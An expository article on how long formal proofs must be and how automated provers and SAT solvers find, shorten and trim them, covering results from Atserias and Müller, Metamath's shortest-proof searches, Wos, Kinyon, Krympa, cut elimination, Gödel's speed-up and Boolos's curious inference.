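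Suppose a lamp is connected to switches through AND and OR gates. Irit Dinur and Shmuel Safra had shown that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can come close to finding the fewest switches that light the lamp. Alekhnovich and colleagues translated each circuit into clauses so that deriving that any one switch is on takes m steps. For example, if m is 1,000 and the lamp lights when A and B are both on, or when C is on, a refutation that uses A and B takes a little over 2,000 steps, and one that uses C takes a little over 1,000. A short refutation therefore reveals a small set of switches that light the lamp.

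The clauses in this construction are Horn clauses, a simple type for which programs can quickly find some refutation, so the only difficulty is finding a short one.

These results don't rule out a program that returns a proof of, say, s² steps when the shortest has s. Logicians call a proof system automatizable if a program can find proofs in time polynomial in the size of the formula plus the length of its shortest proof. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) proved that resolution isn't automatizable unless P = NP. This matters in practice because most modern SAT solvers are based on resolution.

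Atserias and Müller convert any SAT problem F into a set of clauses G of size r. If F has a solution, G has a refutation of fewer than r^c steps. If F has no solution, every refutation of G takes more than 2^(r^(1/d)) steps. They can choose c close to 1 and d close to 2. A program that automated resolution would finish quickly in the first case and could not in the second, so timing it would solve SAT.

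The set G is based on the claim that F has a refutation with s lines. If F has a solution, this claim is false and has a short refutation: the solution makes each line of the supposed refutation true in turn, but it can't make the last line, the empty clause, true. If F has no solution, refuting the claim instead means proving that every refutation of F is long, and mathematicians have generally found such lower bounds hard to prove. Atserias and Müller could not show that the most direct version of the claim is hard enough to refute, so they used a more complicated one.

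Others had already reached similar conclusions for stronger systems, which are closer to the reasoning in a logic textbook, by assuming that standard cryptographic schemes such as RSA are secure.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. If P = NP, a program could find a shortest proof in time polynomial in the proof's length. It would try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it found that a proof of k symbols existed, then build the proof one symbol at a time, checking at each point which next symbol could still lead to a complete proof. The polynomial might be too large for this to be practical. If the statement might be unprovable, the program would also still have no value of k at which to give up, because the argument about b does not depend on P versus NP. If P ≠ NP, every program will be too slow for some statements, but these need not be the ones that mathematicians care about.

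### Proofs that are known to be shortest

For small enough problems, computers have established that some proofs are the shortest possible. Many of these proofs use condensed detachment. Ordinary detachment infers B from "A → B" and A, where the arrow means "implies". Condensed detachment first substitutes expressions for variables in both formulas, only as much as needed to make the second formula match the left side of the first (Veroff 2001, *Challenge Problems with Condensed Detachment*). The outline of such a proof determines every formula in it, so there are only finitely many proofs of each length and a program can list them all.

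Metamath's collection of short propositional proofs uses three axioms:

1. p → (q → p)
2. (p → (q → r)) → ((p → q) → (p → r))
3. (¬p → ¬q) → (q → p)

We can prove p → p in two steps. First, we apply axiom 2 to axiom 1. The left side of axiom 2 matches axiom 1 when r is p, which gives (p → q) → (p → p). Then we apply this formula to axiom 1. The formula's left side, p → q, matches axiom 1 when q is replaced by q → p, which gives p → p.

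Metamath users write this proof as DD211, where each D stands for one use of the rule and each digit for an axiom. They count every character as a step, which gives the proof a tree count of five.

A person can check by hand that no proof of p → p is shorter. A proof always has an odd number of characters, so a shorter one would have one or three. The only one-character proofs are the three axioms, and none of them is p → p. A three-character proof applies one axiom to another or to itself, which gives nine combinations. Axiom 3 can't be applied to any of the axioms, because its left side doesn't match any of them, and the other six combinations give formulas other than p → p.

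Computer scientist Samiro Discher has carried out this kind of search on a much larger scale. The Metamath list contains the shortest known proofs of nearly two hundred propositional theorems, most of them from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Discher (2022), in *My contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project*, reported an exhaustive search of proofs with up to 29 steps. After the program removed redundant proofs, 6 remained with three steps, 12 with five and 3,449,251 with 29.

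At the longer lengths, each increase of two steps roughly tripled the number of proofs. Generating the candidates with 29 steps took Discher's home computer just under an hour, but removing those whose conclusions were special cases of others took more than 17 days. The search has since reached 39 steps on a computing cluster. The documentation for Discher's program, *pmGenerator*, lists 481 gigabytes of data for that length, which take about 1.3 terabytes of memory to load.

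If a theorem has no proof of 39 steps or fewer, a proof with 41 steps must be the shortest. Most of the harder theorems on the list are well beyond this range.

Stickel, in *Finding Very Short Proofs*, instead measures proofs by graph size, counting only uses of the rule. Finding a proof guaranteed to be shortest by this measure is generally practical up to about ten steps. From a single axiom, each new step can combine any two of the formulas found so far, so there are up to (n!)² derivations with n steps, or about 13 trillion for n = 10. Stickel's program discards many of them, such as those with a step that the final result never uses, but each extra step still makes the search 10 to 20 times larger.

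Stickel's example comes from a logic whose only connective is "if and only if". A formula called XCB can serve as the only axiom for this logic. An earlier proof from XCB that every statement is equivalent to itself took 11 steps. Stickel found one with ten steps and showed by exhaustive search that none is shorter. The theorem is very simple, but some of the intermediate formulas are several times longer than the axiom.

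The prover Otter can find short proofs but can't guarantee that they are the shortest. It favors short formulas regardless of how many steps they take to derive. It also discards a formula when it finds a more general one, even if the general one took more steps to derive.

### Asking a solver whether a shorter proof exists

Propositional logic, unlike first-order logic, has a computable bound on the length of shortest proofs. Peitl and Szeider, in *Finding the Hardest Formulas for Resolution*, note that every contradictory set of clauses with n variables has a resolution refutation of at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 clauses, and that some sets need this many. The bound is 15 clauses for three variables and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

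Peitl and Szeider turn the question of whether a refutation with s clauses exists into a SAT problem, so that a SAT solver can answer it. Atserias and Müller's claim that F has a refutation with s lines is an encoding of this kind, and they set it out in full. For each of the s positions in the refutation, yes-or-no variables record:

- which variables of F appear in the clause, and whether "not" precedes them
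- whether the clause comes from F or from two earlier clauses
- which two clauses those are, and which variable the resolution rule removes

Further conditions require each clause to follow correctly from its sources and the last clause to be empty. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, those values describe a refutation. If it shows that no such values exist, there is no refutation with s clauses. The search starts with a small s and increases it by one until the solver finds a refutation, which is then a shortest one.

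The encoding grows quickly. For a set of eight clauses with three variables and a refutation of 15 clauses, Atserias and Müller's version has 765 yes-or-no variables. Swapping two independent steps gives a different solution to the SAT problem but essentially the same refutation, a difficulty that already affected Hilbert's idea of a unique simplest proof. A solver could waste a lot of time ruling out the same refutation in every possible order. Peitl and Szeider therefore add conditions that exclude many of these duplicates.

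With this method they identified the hardest sets of each size from one to ten clauses, meaning those whose shortest refutations are longest, and computed the exact length of those refutations. The Pythagorean triples problem, by comparison, involves thousands of clauses, because each triple needs one clause to rule out its numbers all being red and another to rule out their all being blue.

In *How to Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability*, Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues used a different approach, called branch and bound. Their program builds refutations piece by piece and abandons a partial one as soon as it can't lead to anything shorter than the best found so far. They wanted to know how much longer SAT solvers' proofs are than the shortest possible ones, since the solvers don't guarantee that their proofs are the shortest.

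### What "shortest known" means

Most proofs that people call short have no such guarantee. The Metamath list calls its entries "shortest known", and they keep getting shorter. One entry proves that "if and only if" is associative, meaning that the grouping of three statements doesn't matter. Its proof had 2,127 steps until Discher reduced it to 1,883 in 2022. By February 2025 it had 1,579, according to Discher's *Massive improvements found for pmproofs.txt and 1-base challenge* (2025), which shortened 38 entries by 1,430 steps in total. The shortest of those 38 proofs has 87 steps, more than twice the length that exhaustive search has reached.

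Discher also runs a challenge to find short proofs from seven formulas, each of which can serve as the only axiom of propositional logic. In March 2024 the proofs had 3,207,984 steps in total, and three were still missing. By February 2025 the total had fallen to 22,561. *Application for a Computing Time Project on the RWTH Compute Cluster* (Discher, 2026) gives a total of 18,547 for March 2026, when the best proven lower bound was 3,913. Sixteen of the proofs are known to be shortest. In a newer challenge, to derive the seven axioms from one another, none of the 42 proofs is known to be shortest.

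The true minimum for the first challenge could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth of the current total to nearly the full total. A "shortest known" proof is the shortest anyone has found so far for a given set of axioms and way of counting length. For a long Lean proof, exhaustive search is infeasible, so the term usually means only that people and programs have stopped finding improvements.

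## How do automated theorem provers shorten the proofs they find?

Exhaustive search is impractical for most theorems, so people who want a shorter proof usually rerun the prover with different settings. This works surprisingly well because the basic search method doesn't factor in proof length, so the first proof tends to be much longer than necessary.

### How a prover searches

Most automated theorem provers rely on a loop called the given-clause algorithm. It uses two lists of clauses. The waiting list contains clauses that the program has kept but not yet worked with, and the usable list contains those it can draw inferences from. Kinyon describes the loop, which has four steps:

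1. Select a clause from the waiting list, known as the given clause, and move it to the usable list.
2. Combine the given clause with clauses on the usable list in every way that the inference rules allow.
3. Simplify each new clause and test whether it is worth keeping.
4. Add the clauses that pass to the waiting list and return to step 1.

The loop ends when the program derives a contradiction, which completes the proof, or when the waiting list is empty. McCune explains in the *OTTER 3.3 Reference Manual* (2003) that having two lists prevents duplicated work. Suppose clauses A and B are both waiting and together imply C. If the program selects A first, it doesn't combine A with B, because B isn't usable yet. It derives C only once, after it has also selected B.

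The choice of given clause largely determines how the search goes. A program that always selects the oldest clause eventually reaches every clause but spends a lot of time on useless ones. A program that always selects the lightest clause, the one with the fewest symbols, finds simple facts quickly but may never reach a heavy clause that the proof needs. Prover9 combines the two strategies in a cycle of nine selections. It takes the oldest clause, then the four lightest that come from reasoning back from the denied conclusion, then the four lightest from reasoning forward. McCune chose these numbers by experiment.

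The tests in step 3 keep the waiting list manageable. Otter can discard a clause that exceeds a limit on weight or number of variables. It also discards a clause that an existing one already covers, a test called subsumption. For example, Argonne National Laboratory's *A Summary of Strategy Used by Argonne's Automated Deduction Software* notes that the program doesn't need 0 + a = a once it has 0 + x = x for every x.

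None of this depends on how many steps a clause took to derive, so subsumption can lengthen proofs. If the program derives a clause in 40 steps and later finds a 5-step derivation of the same clause, it discards the second copy because the first already covers it. Any proof that uses the clause then includes the 40-step derivation.

Provers can find much longer proofs than a skilled person would. *Investigations into Proof Structures* discusses a theorem that the logician Jan Łukasiewicz proved in 28 steps, leaving out some small ones. The prover Otter filled in the gaps, which brought the proof to 36 steps. The provers E and Vampire searched for their own proofs and found ones of 88 and 148 steps, respectively, although the three programs count steps differently.

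### Wos's methods at Argonne

Larry Wos of Argonne National Laboratory, where Otter was developed, worked on shortening proofs on and off for almost a decade before describing his methods in *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning* (Wos, 2002). One method, an Otter option called ancestor subsumption, corrects the subsumption problem. When Otter has two copies of the same clause, it counts the ancestors of each copy (the clauses in its derivation) and keeps the copy with fewer. With this option, Otter would replace the 40-step derivation with the 5-step one.

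However, combining the shortest derivation of each clause does not always give the shortest proof, because derivations can share steps. Suppose a proof needs clauses A and B, and B takes 20 steps. A has a 5-step derivation that shares nothing with B's, and a 12-step derivation that shares 10 steps with B's. The proof takes 25 steps with the 5-step derivation of A and 22 with the 12-step one, but ancestor subsumption keeps the 5-step derivation.

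Wos developed a strategy called cramming to shorten proofs of theorems that have several parts. Otter starts from the longest of the parts' proofs and tries to prove the other parts from its steps, adding as few new ones as possible. In one study, Wos shortened the whole proof by replacing a 10-step proof of one part with a 35-step proof.

He also blocked individual steps. The user tells Otter to discard a chosen clause from the current proof whenever it appears, so the search has to reach the conclusion another way. Nobody can tell in advance whether the new proof will be longer or shorter. A companion program automates this by blocking one step after another and running Otter each time.

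In a fourth method, the resonance strategy, the user supplies formulas whose shape looks promising, often steps from an earlier proof. Otter prioritizes new clauses with the same shape, ignoring which variable appears where.

Wos combined several of these methods to find and shorten a proof that a 23-letter formula can serve as the only axiom for propositional logic. Łukasiewicz had stated this without proof in the 1930s. Wos gave Otter 68 of Łukasiewicz's theorems as shapes to look for, and in early runs he temporarily let Otter assume the ones it had already proved. After he removed these assumptions, Otter found a complete 200-step proof. After more than a year of intermittent work, he had a 50-step proof.

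Equivalential logic, the logic of "if and only if", gave similar results. In *Vanquishing the XCB Question*, Wos, Ulrich and Fitelson first proved in 71 steps that XCB is a single axiom for this logic, then shortened the proof to 25 steps. Proofs for two other single axioms fell from 159 steps to 19 and from 83 to 21.

The 25-step proof is still hard to read. Two of its formulas have 47 symbols each, and without condensed detachment it would include two formulas thousands of symbols long.

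### Reusing one proof to find another

Robert Veroff's hints strategy is similar to resonance but compares clauses more precisely. The user supplies a list of clauses as hints, and when the program derives a clause that matches a hint or is more general than one, it selects that clause as soon as possible. Resonance ignores the differences between variables, so in equivalential logic, where formulas contain only variables and one connective, too many clauses match.

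The program still has to derive a hint clause before using it in a proof, so a bad hint can waste time but can't make the proof invalid. Users can therefore take hints from proofs of other theorems.

Veroff called a proof used in this way a proof sketch. Suppose a theorem about distributive lattices, a broad class of ordered structures, is easier to prove for Boolean algebras, which satisfy extra axioms. The user first has the prover find the easier proof and then supplies its steps as hints for the harder search. Some steps will be true of all distributive lattices, but the program may have to derive them without the extra axioms. Others will not, so the program has to complete the proof without them. *Loops with Abelian Inner Mapping Groups*, about a large project that relied heavily on proof sketches, attributes their success partly to the project's many closely related problems.

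*Double-Negation Elimination in Some Propositional Logics* describes a case in which Wos had a 45-step proof of a formula, but 16 of its lines contained double negations, which he wanted to avoid. Michael Beeson's program converted the proof into a 796-line proof without double negations. McCune gave those lines to Otter as hints, and Otter found a 27-line proof.

Much of that drop came from a change in what counts as a step. Beeson's program had written out the substitutions that condensed detachment leaves implicit, and Otter combined them again. The 27-line proof also assumed three extra formulas. Using only the original four axioms, Otter found a 37-step proof, which is still eight steps shorter than Wos's and has no double negations.

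### From 470 steps to 150

Kinyon's method uses a proof as a sketch for the same theorem. He demonstrated it on a result about loops, which resemble groups except that (x∗y)∗z need not equal x∗(y∗z). In a diassociative loop, brackets don't matter in a product built from only two elements. An A-loop is one whose inner mappings, which reflect how far the loop is from being commutative and associative, all preserve the operation. In *Every diassociative A-loop is Moufang*, Kinyon, Kunen and Phillips (2000) used Otter to help settle a question that had been open since 1956. They showed that a loop with both properties satisfies the Moufang identity, a weak form of associativity:

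((x∗y)∗x)∗z = x∗(y∗(x∗z)).

Prover9's first proof of essentially this theorem had 470 steps. Kinyon copied them into the hints list, changed nothing else and ran Prover9 again. He repeated this with each new proof, and from the fourth run on he also limited the weight of the clauses Prover9 could keep.

| Proof | Weight limit | Steps | Level | Heaviest clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 470 | 43 | 87 |
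| Second | none | 265 | 42 | 49 |
| Third | none | 236 | 39 | 49 |
| Fourth | 48 | 192 | 33 | 41 |
| Fifth | 40 | 216 | 35 | 39 |
| Sixth | 38 | 205 | 33 | 34 |
| Seventh | 33 | 195 | 29 | 34 |
| Eighth | 30 | 183 | 30 | 34 |
| After more rounds | 24 | 150 | 40 | 34 |
| Last | 24 | 150 | 29 | 34 |

Two of the theorem's assumptions have weight 34, and Prover9 never applies the limit to assumptions, so the last column can't fall below 34.

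Prover9 can find a different proof when it has an earlier one as hints, because the hints change the order in which it selects clauses, and an early change affects the rest of the search. The first search went through 935 given clauses and the second, with hints, only 169. In the second, clauses that had mattered in the first search came up early, so Prover9 could combine them before it had derived many of the less direct ones.

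Kinyon calls a proof stable if using it as hints produces essentially the same proof. In his experience, the first proof is very unstable. Repeating the process may eventually lead to a stable proof, but often the length just rises and falls.

The weight limit forces a larger change. The second and third proofs both contained a clause of weight 49. With a limit of 48, Prover9 discarded that clause and found a proof that was 44 steps shorter. The next limit, 40, ruled out a clause of weight 41 in the new proof, but avoiding that clause lengthened the proof to 216 steps. With limits below 24, the waiting list ran out before Prover9 found any proof.

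Kinyon continued from the 216-step proof even though he already had one with 192 steps, and three runs later he had a 183-step proof. If he had accepted only shorter proofs, he would have had to stop at 192 steps or try some other change. The proof's level, which is the length of its longest chain of inferences, rose from 30 to 40 even as the proof shrank from 183 steps to 150. To lower the level, Kinyon had Prover9 select hints by age instead of weight for one run, then returned to the usual order. A couple of runs later he had a proof with 150 steps and level 29.

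These step counts leave out rewriting. When Prover9 derives a clause containing e∗x, where e is the identity element, it can replace e∗x with x without adding to the reported length. Kinyon does not report how many such replacements these proofs used, so the drop from 470 to 150 steps may overstate how much shorter the reasoning became.

### Proving every step again

In 2025, Tao set a public challenge that drew on the Equational Theories Project. Vampire had proved that law 650, x = x∗(y∗((z∗x)∗y)), implies law 448, x = x∗(y∗(z∗(x∗z))). The proof had 62 steps and Tao couldn't make sense of it, so he asked for another proof, found by any means.

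Kinyon applied his own method without looking at Vampire's proof. He posted a 27-step Prover9 proof on the Lean community's forum (Tao and Kinyon, 2025), which also showed the stronger result that law 650 forces x∗y = x for all x and y. Law 448 follows because its right-hand side has the form x∗(something), which equals x. This short explanation is probably more useful to a reader than having 35 fewer steps.

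Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026), in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, automated the search for a shorter proof with a tool called Krympa, which uses Vampire together with Twee, a prover that specialises in equations. Neither prover had found a short proof of Tao's problem on its own; Twee's had 137 steps.

Krympa first turns Vampire's proof by contradiction into a direct one. It then treats each intermediate equation as a theorem in its own right and gives both provers up to three versions of it:

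- In the big-step version they must prove the equation from the axioms alone, which may lead to a completely different derivation.
- In the small-step version they can also use the equations that come before it in Vampire's proof.
- In the abstracted version Krympa replaces part of the equation with a new variable. The more general statement may be false, but if it's true, it may be easier to prove.

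Krympa keeps the shortest proof of each equation. It then tries different ways of dividing the main proof into three segments, has the provers search for a shorter version of each, and joins the best results. Searching in segments makes the problem manageable but prevents Krympa from considering every possible combination.

Krympa's proof for Tao's challenge has 20 steps, 13 from Twee and 7 from Vampire. Counted the same way, Kinyon's has 24. Bruno Le Floch worked out another by hand with the help of several Prover9 runs, and Kondylidou and colleagues consider it about as long as theirs.

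They also ran Krympa on 1,431 implications from the project. Most already had short proofs, and the average length fell from 6.6 steps to 4.5. For the 117 proofs that started with at least 15 steps, the average fell from 26.3 to 11.4, and one went from 180 steps to 34.

The largest reduction was from 151 steps to 10. The new proof starts from the axiom x = y∗((z∗x)∗(y∗x)) and aims to show that x∗x = (y∗(z∗x))∗x. The first two steps give

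(x∗y)∗(z∗y) = z∗(y∗y).

The axiom also gives y = x∗((x∗y)∗(x∗y)). By the equation just proved, with z replaced by x, the part after the first x equals x∗(y∗y). Therefore

y = x∗(x∗(y∗y)).

In other words, for any x, if you square y and then multiply by x on the left twice, you get y back. The remaining seven steps use only these two equations. A patient reader can check the whole proof on paper and remember the second equation, which would be hard to pick out among 151 steps.

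Giving Krympa more to choose from does not always shorten its proofs either. The average of 11.4 came from using only the small-step and abstracted versions, and adding the big-step version raised it to 11.8. Each prover had ten seconds per attempt, so small differences in speed could decide whether it found a proof, and the extra results sometimes led Krympa to divide the main proof in a worse way. Krympa also minimises only the number of steps, so a shorter proof may contain longer formulas. Kondylidou and colleagues suggest taking formula size into account in future.

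### Trimming the proofs of SAT solvers

Proofs from SAT solvers can contain clauses that are never used to reach the final contradiction, unlike the proofs printed by Prover9 or Vampire. A solver tries out values for the variables, and when they lead to a contradiction, it learns a new clause that rules out the combination responsible. It writes each learned clause to a file. When the last one is the empty clause, the file is a clausal proof that the original clauses are contradictory. The enormous proof about Pythagorean triples has this form.

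*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes the simplest way to check a learned clause. The checker assumes that the clause is false and follows the consequences. Whenever all but one of the possibilities in another clause are false, the remaining one must be true, which may force further values. If every possibility in some clause becomes false, the learned clause follows from the others.

*Even shorter proofs without new variables* (2023) explains that a solver usually records every clause it learns because it can't determine in advance which ones it will need. A checker can remove the unused clauses by working backwards from the empty clause. It first marks the clauses it used to check the empty clause. Then it goes back through the file, checking each marked clause and marking the clauses used in that check. It skips any clause that is still unmarked when it reaches it, and the marked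 clauses form the trimmed proof.

Heule, Hunt and Wetzler, in *Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs*, give a small example with six original clauses:

1. not b or c
2. a or c
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b
5. a or not b
6. b or not c

The solver learns "not b", "not a" and "c", in that order, followed by the empty clause. To check the empty clause, the checker can start from "not b". Clause 6 then makes c false, which contradicts "c". The checker marks "not b", "c" and clause 6. To check "c", it assumes that c is false. Clause 2 then makes a true, clause 3 makes b true, and every possibility in clause 1 is false. The checker marks these three clauses. It skips "not a", which it has not marked. Finally, it confirms "not b" using clauses 4 and 5. The trimmed proof consists of "not b", "c" and the empty clause.

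The result depends on the order in which the checker follows consequences. It could instead have started with both "not b" and "not a". Clause 2 would then make c true and clause 6 would fail, so the checker would keep "not a" and skip "c". It could confirm "not a" using clause 3 and "not b". The trimmed proof would be just as long but would no longer need clause 1.

Heule and colleagues built DRUP-trim, a tool that follows consequences through marked clauses first, so that it marks as few new ones as possible. They tested it with PicoSAT, a solver that can also record which clauses it used to derive each learned clause. Proofs trimmed by DRUP-trim had on average 21 per cent fewer clauses than the ones PicoSAT produced from its own records, and relied on 11 per cent fewer of the original clauses. These figures compare two ways of extracting a proof, so they do not measure how much of the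 solver's full output the tool removed.

However, the number of times that one clause was used to justify another was about four times higher on average with DRUP-trim, mostly because of a few extreme cases. This number is related to the size of the proof when every resolution step is written out, so a proof with fewer learned clauses can need more resolution steps for each one.

*count-catcher* (2026) turns the output of programs that count a formula's solutions into Lean theorems. It first trims the proof to the clauses that the empty clause depends on. Then, where possible, it merges any clause used just once into the step that uses it. The proof has fewer steps, but the merged steps contain the same reasoning.

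### What deletion can't do

Suppose someone calculates 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100 by adding one number at a time. This takes 99 additions, and each depends on the one before, so none can be left out. A much shorter method pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add to 101. Deleting steps from the first calculation can't produce the second, because the pairs never appear in it.

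Trimming a clausal proof has the same limit. It can select among the clauses the solver learned and among ways of justifying them, but it can't add a clause the solver never learned. For small random formulas with at least 30 clauses, the solver CaDiCaL typically produces proofs at least 50 per cent longer than the shortest possible. To shorten a proof further, Heule and colleagues suggest giving the solver only the original clauses the trimmed proof used and letting it search again. The new proof is sometimes shorter and sometimes longer, as with Kinyon's reruns.

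Trimming would not have shortened Vampire's 62-step proof, because every step contributed to its conclusion. The equation x∗y = x, which makes the result easy to explain, came from a new search.

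## How much shorter do lemmas, definitions and stronger logics make a proof?

Rerunning a prover or trimming its output usually cuts a proof to some fraction of its original length. A well-chosen lemma can shorten it far more, and a stronger logic can shorten it even more than a lemma.

### From 1,024 steps to 21

Suppose that P(0) is true and that, for every whole number x, P(x) implies P(x+1). We can prove P(1024) by applying this rule at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 1,023, which takes 1,024 uses.

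Lemmas make this much shorter. Assume P(x) for an unspecified x. One use of the rule gives P(x+1) and another gives P(x+2), which proves lemma 1, that P(x) implies P(x+2) for every x. Using lemma 1 twice gives lemma 2, that P(x) implies P(x+4), and using lemma 2 twice gives lemma 3, that P(x) implies P(x+8). Continuing this way, lemma 10 is that P(x) implies P(x+1,024). The ten lemmas take two steps each, and applying lemma 10 to P(0) takes one more, so the proof of P(1,024) has 21 steps.

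Every step of the long proof is about a different number, so no step repeats, and drawing the proof as a graph instead of a tree would not make it shorter. The lemmas help because each one holds for every x, so one short proof covers many numbers.

Without lemmas, a proof needs all 1,024 uses of the rule. If it never applied the rule at 500, everything it relied on would still be true when P held for the numbers up to 500 and failed from 501 on. P(1024) would then be false, so the proof could not have established it. Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014) give the general version in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*. Reaching P(2ⁿ) takes 2ⁿ uses of the rule without lemmas, but only a number of steps proportional to n with them. They compare the longer proof to writing a number as a row of strokes and the shorter one to writing it in binary.

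### Expanding the lemmas

Proof theorists call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove every cut from a first-order proof, a procedure called cut elimination. Roughly, it replaces each use of a lemma with the lemma's own proof, rewritten for the case at hand. In the example, the use of lemma 10 at 0 becomes two uses of lemma 9, at 0 and 512, and those become four uses of lemma 8. The number keeps doubling until only 1,024 uses of the original rule remain. With twenty lemmas instead of ten, cut elimination would expand the proof from 41 steps to 1,048,576.

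A cut-free proof contains only pieces of the theorem's own statement, with particular values filled in, so a program searching for one doesn't have to guess useful intermediate statements from an infinite supply. Automated theorem provers mostly search for cut-free proofs, or for proofs that are easy to convert to cut-free ones, and so they give up much of the shortening that lemmas could provide.

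Lemmas can shorten a proof much more than exponentially. Call n a safe jump if P(x) implies P(x+n) for every x. The rule that P(x) implies P(x+1) makes 1 a safe jump, and doubling a safe jump gives another. Call k a safe exponent if multiplying any safe jump by 2ᵏ gives another safe jump. Then 1 is a safe exponent, because multiplying by 2¹ is doubling. If k is a safe exponent, so is 2k, because one can multiply by 2ᵏ twice. Ten doublings show that 1,024 is a safe exponent, so 2¹⁰²⁴ is a safe jump. Taking basic arithmetic for granted, this proves P(2¹⁰²⁴) in about two dozen steps. A cut-free proof must apply the rule once for every number below 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits.

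More definitions of this sort add more exponentials. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found theorems that have proofs of length n but whose cut-free proofs grow like the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536. Each number in the sequence is 2 to the power of the one before, so the next has 19,729 digits.

Simple lemmas can't achieve this, because lemmas that make one plain claim about every x shorten a proof at most exponentially (*The problem of Pi_2-cut-introduction*, 2016). The lemmas about safe exponents are more complex, because a claim about every safe jump has another "for every x" inside it.

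### Gödel's speed-up theorem

A lemma has to be a statement in the language of the proof, so a richer language allows more lemmas. Statements in first-order arithmetic can be about all numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds statements about all properties of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds statements about all properties of those properties, and so on.

In a 1936 note, Gödel announced that no computable function bounds how much each step up this ladder can shorten proofs. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems of the weaker system have a proof of some length k in the stronger system but no proof of length f(k) or less in the weaker one.

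Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a simple argument for results of this kind, with length measured in symbols. The stronger system proves some statement S that the weaker one can't, such as the statement that the weaker system never reaches a contradiction. For any statement A, the stronger system then has a short proof of "S or A", which proves S and adds "or A". Suppose some computable function f limited how much longer the weaker system's proofs could be. A program could then decide whether the weaker system proves "S or A" by checking every possible proof up to that length. But the weaker system proves "S or A" exactly when A follows from that system plus the assumption that S is false, and no program can decide that for every A. So no such f exists.

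Statements like "S or A" are artificial. In 1987 the American philosopher George Boolos published an example that is easier to picture.

### Boolos's curious inference

Boolos's inference has five assumptions. With numerals in place of his symbols, they are:

1. f(x, 1) = 2
2. f(1, y+1) = f(1, y) + 2
3. f(x+1, y+1) = f(x, f(x+1, y))
4. D(1)
5. D(x) implies D(x+1)

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), and the difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). The assumptions make f(1, y) equal to 2y and f(2, y) equal to 2ʸ. Next, f(3, y) is a tower of y twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger.

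The obvious proof starts from D(1) and applies assumption 5 until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos showed that every cut-free first-order proof has about f(5, 5) steps, far more than could fit in the universe. First-order lemmas don't shorten the proof enough, because eliminating them gives a proof whose length is at most a tower of exponentials about as high as the original proof is long. f(5, 5) is a tower whose height is too large to write out in digits.

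The proof is short in second-order logic because we can reason about properties. Call a property inductive if 1 has it and x+1 has it whenever x does. D is inductive by assumptions 4 and 5, so it is enough to show that f(5, 5) has every inductive property. Let p(x, y) mean that f(x, y) has every inductive property, and call x good if p(x, y) is an inductive property of y.

First, 1 is good. The value f(1, 1) is 2, which has every inductive property. If f(1, y) has them all, so does f(1, y) + 2, which is f(1, y+1).

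Next, if x is good, so is x+1. The value f(x+1, 1) is again 2. Now suppose that f(x+1, y) has every inductive property. Because x is good, one of those properties is p(x, ·), so f(x, f(x+1, y)) also has every inductive property. By assumption 3, this number is f(x+1, y+1).

Applying this lemma four times, starting from 1, shows that 5 is good. Since 5 has every inductive property, p(5, 5) is true. Therefore f(5, 5) has every inductive property, including D.

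The proof never calculates f(5, 5). It defines p in terms of all properties, and its central step uses p as one of those properties. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, point out that first-order logic can't express the lemma this requires. That limit applies only to the five assumptions on their own. If the axioms of set theory are added, sets can take the place of properties. Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown had a version of the short proof checked in Mizar, a proof assistant based on set theory.

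Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, tested whether higher-order provers, which can reason about properties, could find the short proof on their own. None could. The researchers then supplied two definitions by hand, "inductive" and p, but no lemmas. E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. E's proof had 45 inferences, and E generated the key lemmas itself, including the one that takes x to x+1. With the two definitions combined into one, E needed only 0.3 seconds, but the other provers failed.

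The provers could find the lemmas once they had the definitions, but they could not find the definitions. Benzmüller and colleagues attribute this to the field's long focus on cut-free search. They also think the definitions take less insight than they seem to, because whenever a problem defines a function step by step, a program could routinely define "inductive" and check whether the function's values have every inductive property. In October 2026, they still described the definition as something a person supplies.

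### The mutilated chessboard

A stronger inference rule can shorten a proof even in propositional logic. A chessboard with two opposite corners removed can't be covered with dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares, because every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners have the same colour. John McCarthy posed this puzzle in 1964 as a challenge for automated reasoning.

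SAT solvers normally get a version without colours, with one yes-or-no variable for each position a domino could take and clauses that require exactly one domino on each square. Every resolution proof that no covering exists is exponentially long. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that the solver Kissat produced a proof of more than 65 million clauses for a 20×20 board.

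In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, Heule, Kiesl and Biere used a stronger rule than resolution, called propagation redundancy (PR). In resolution, each new clause has to follow from earlier ones. PR also permits some clauses that don't follow but can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. Mathematicians reason this way when they write "without loss of generality".

Heule and colleagues examined PR proofs generated by a modified version of the solver Lingeling and noticed a few very short clauses. These clauses ruled out small patterns of dominoes, such as two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other. Two vertical dominoes would cover the same four squares, so if a covering contains the horizontal pair, another has the vertical pair instead. The solver can therefore ignore the horizontal pair.

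It can also ignore a horizontal domino that sits directly on top of two vertical ones, because moving the vertical dominoes up one square and putting the horizontal one underneath covers the same six squares. These swaps can't go on forever, since each one either reduces the number of horizontal dominoes or moves one further down.

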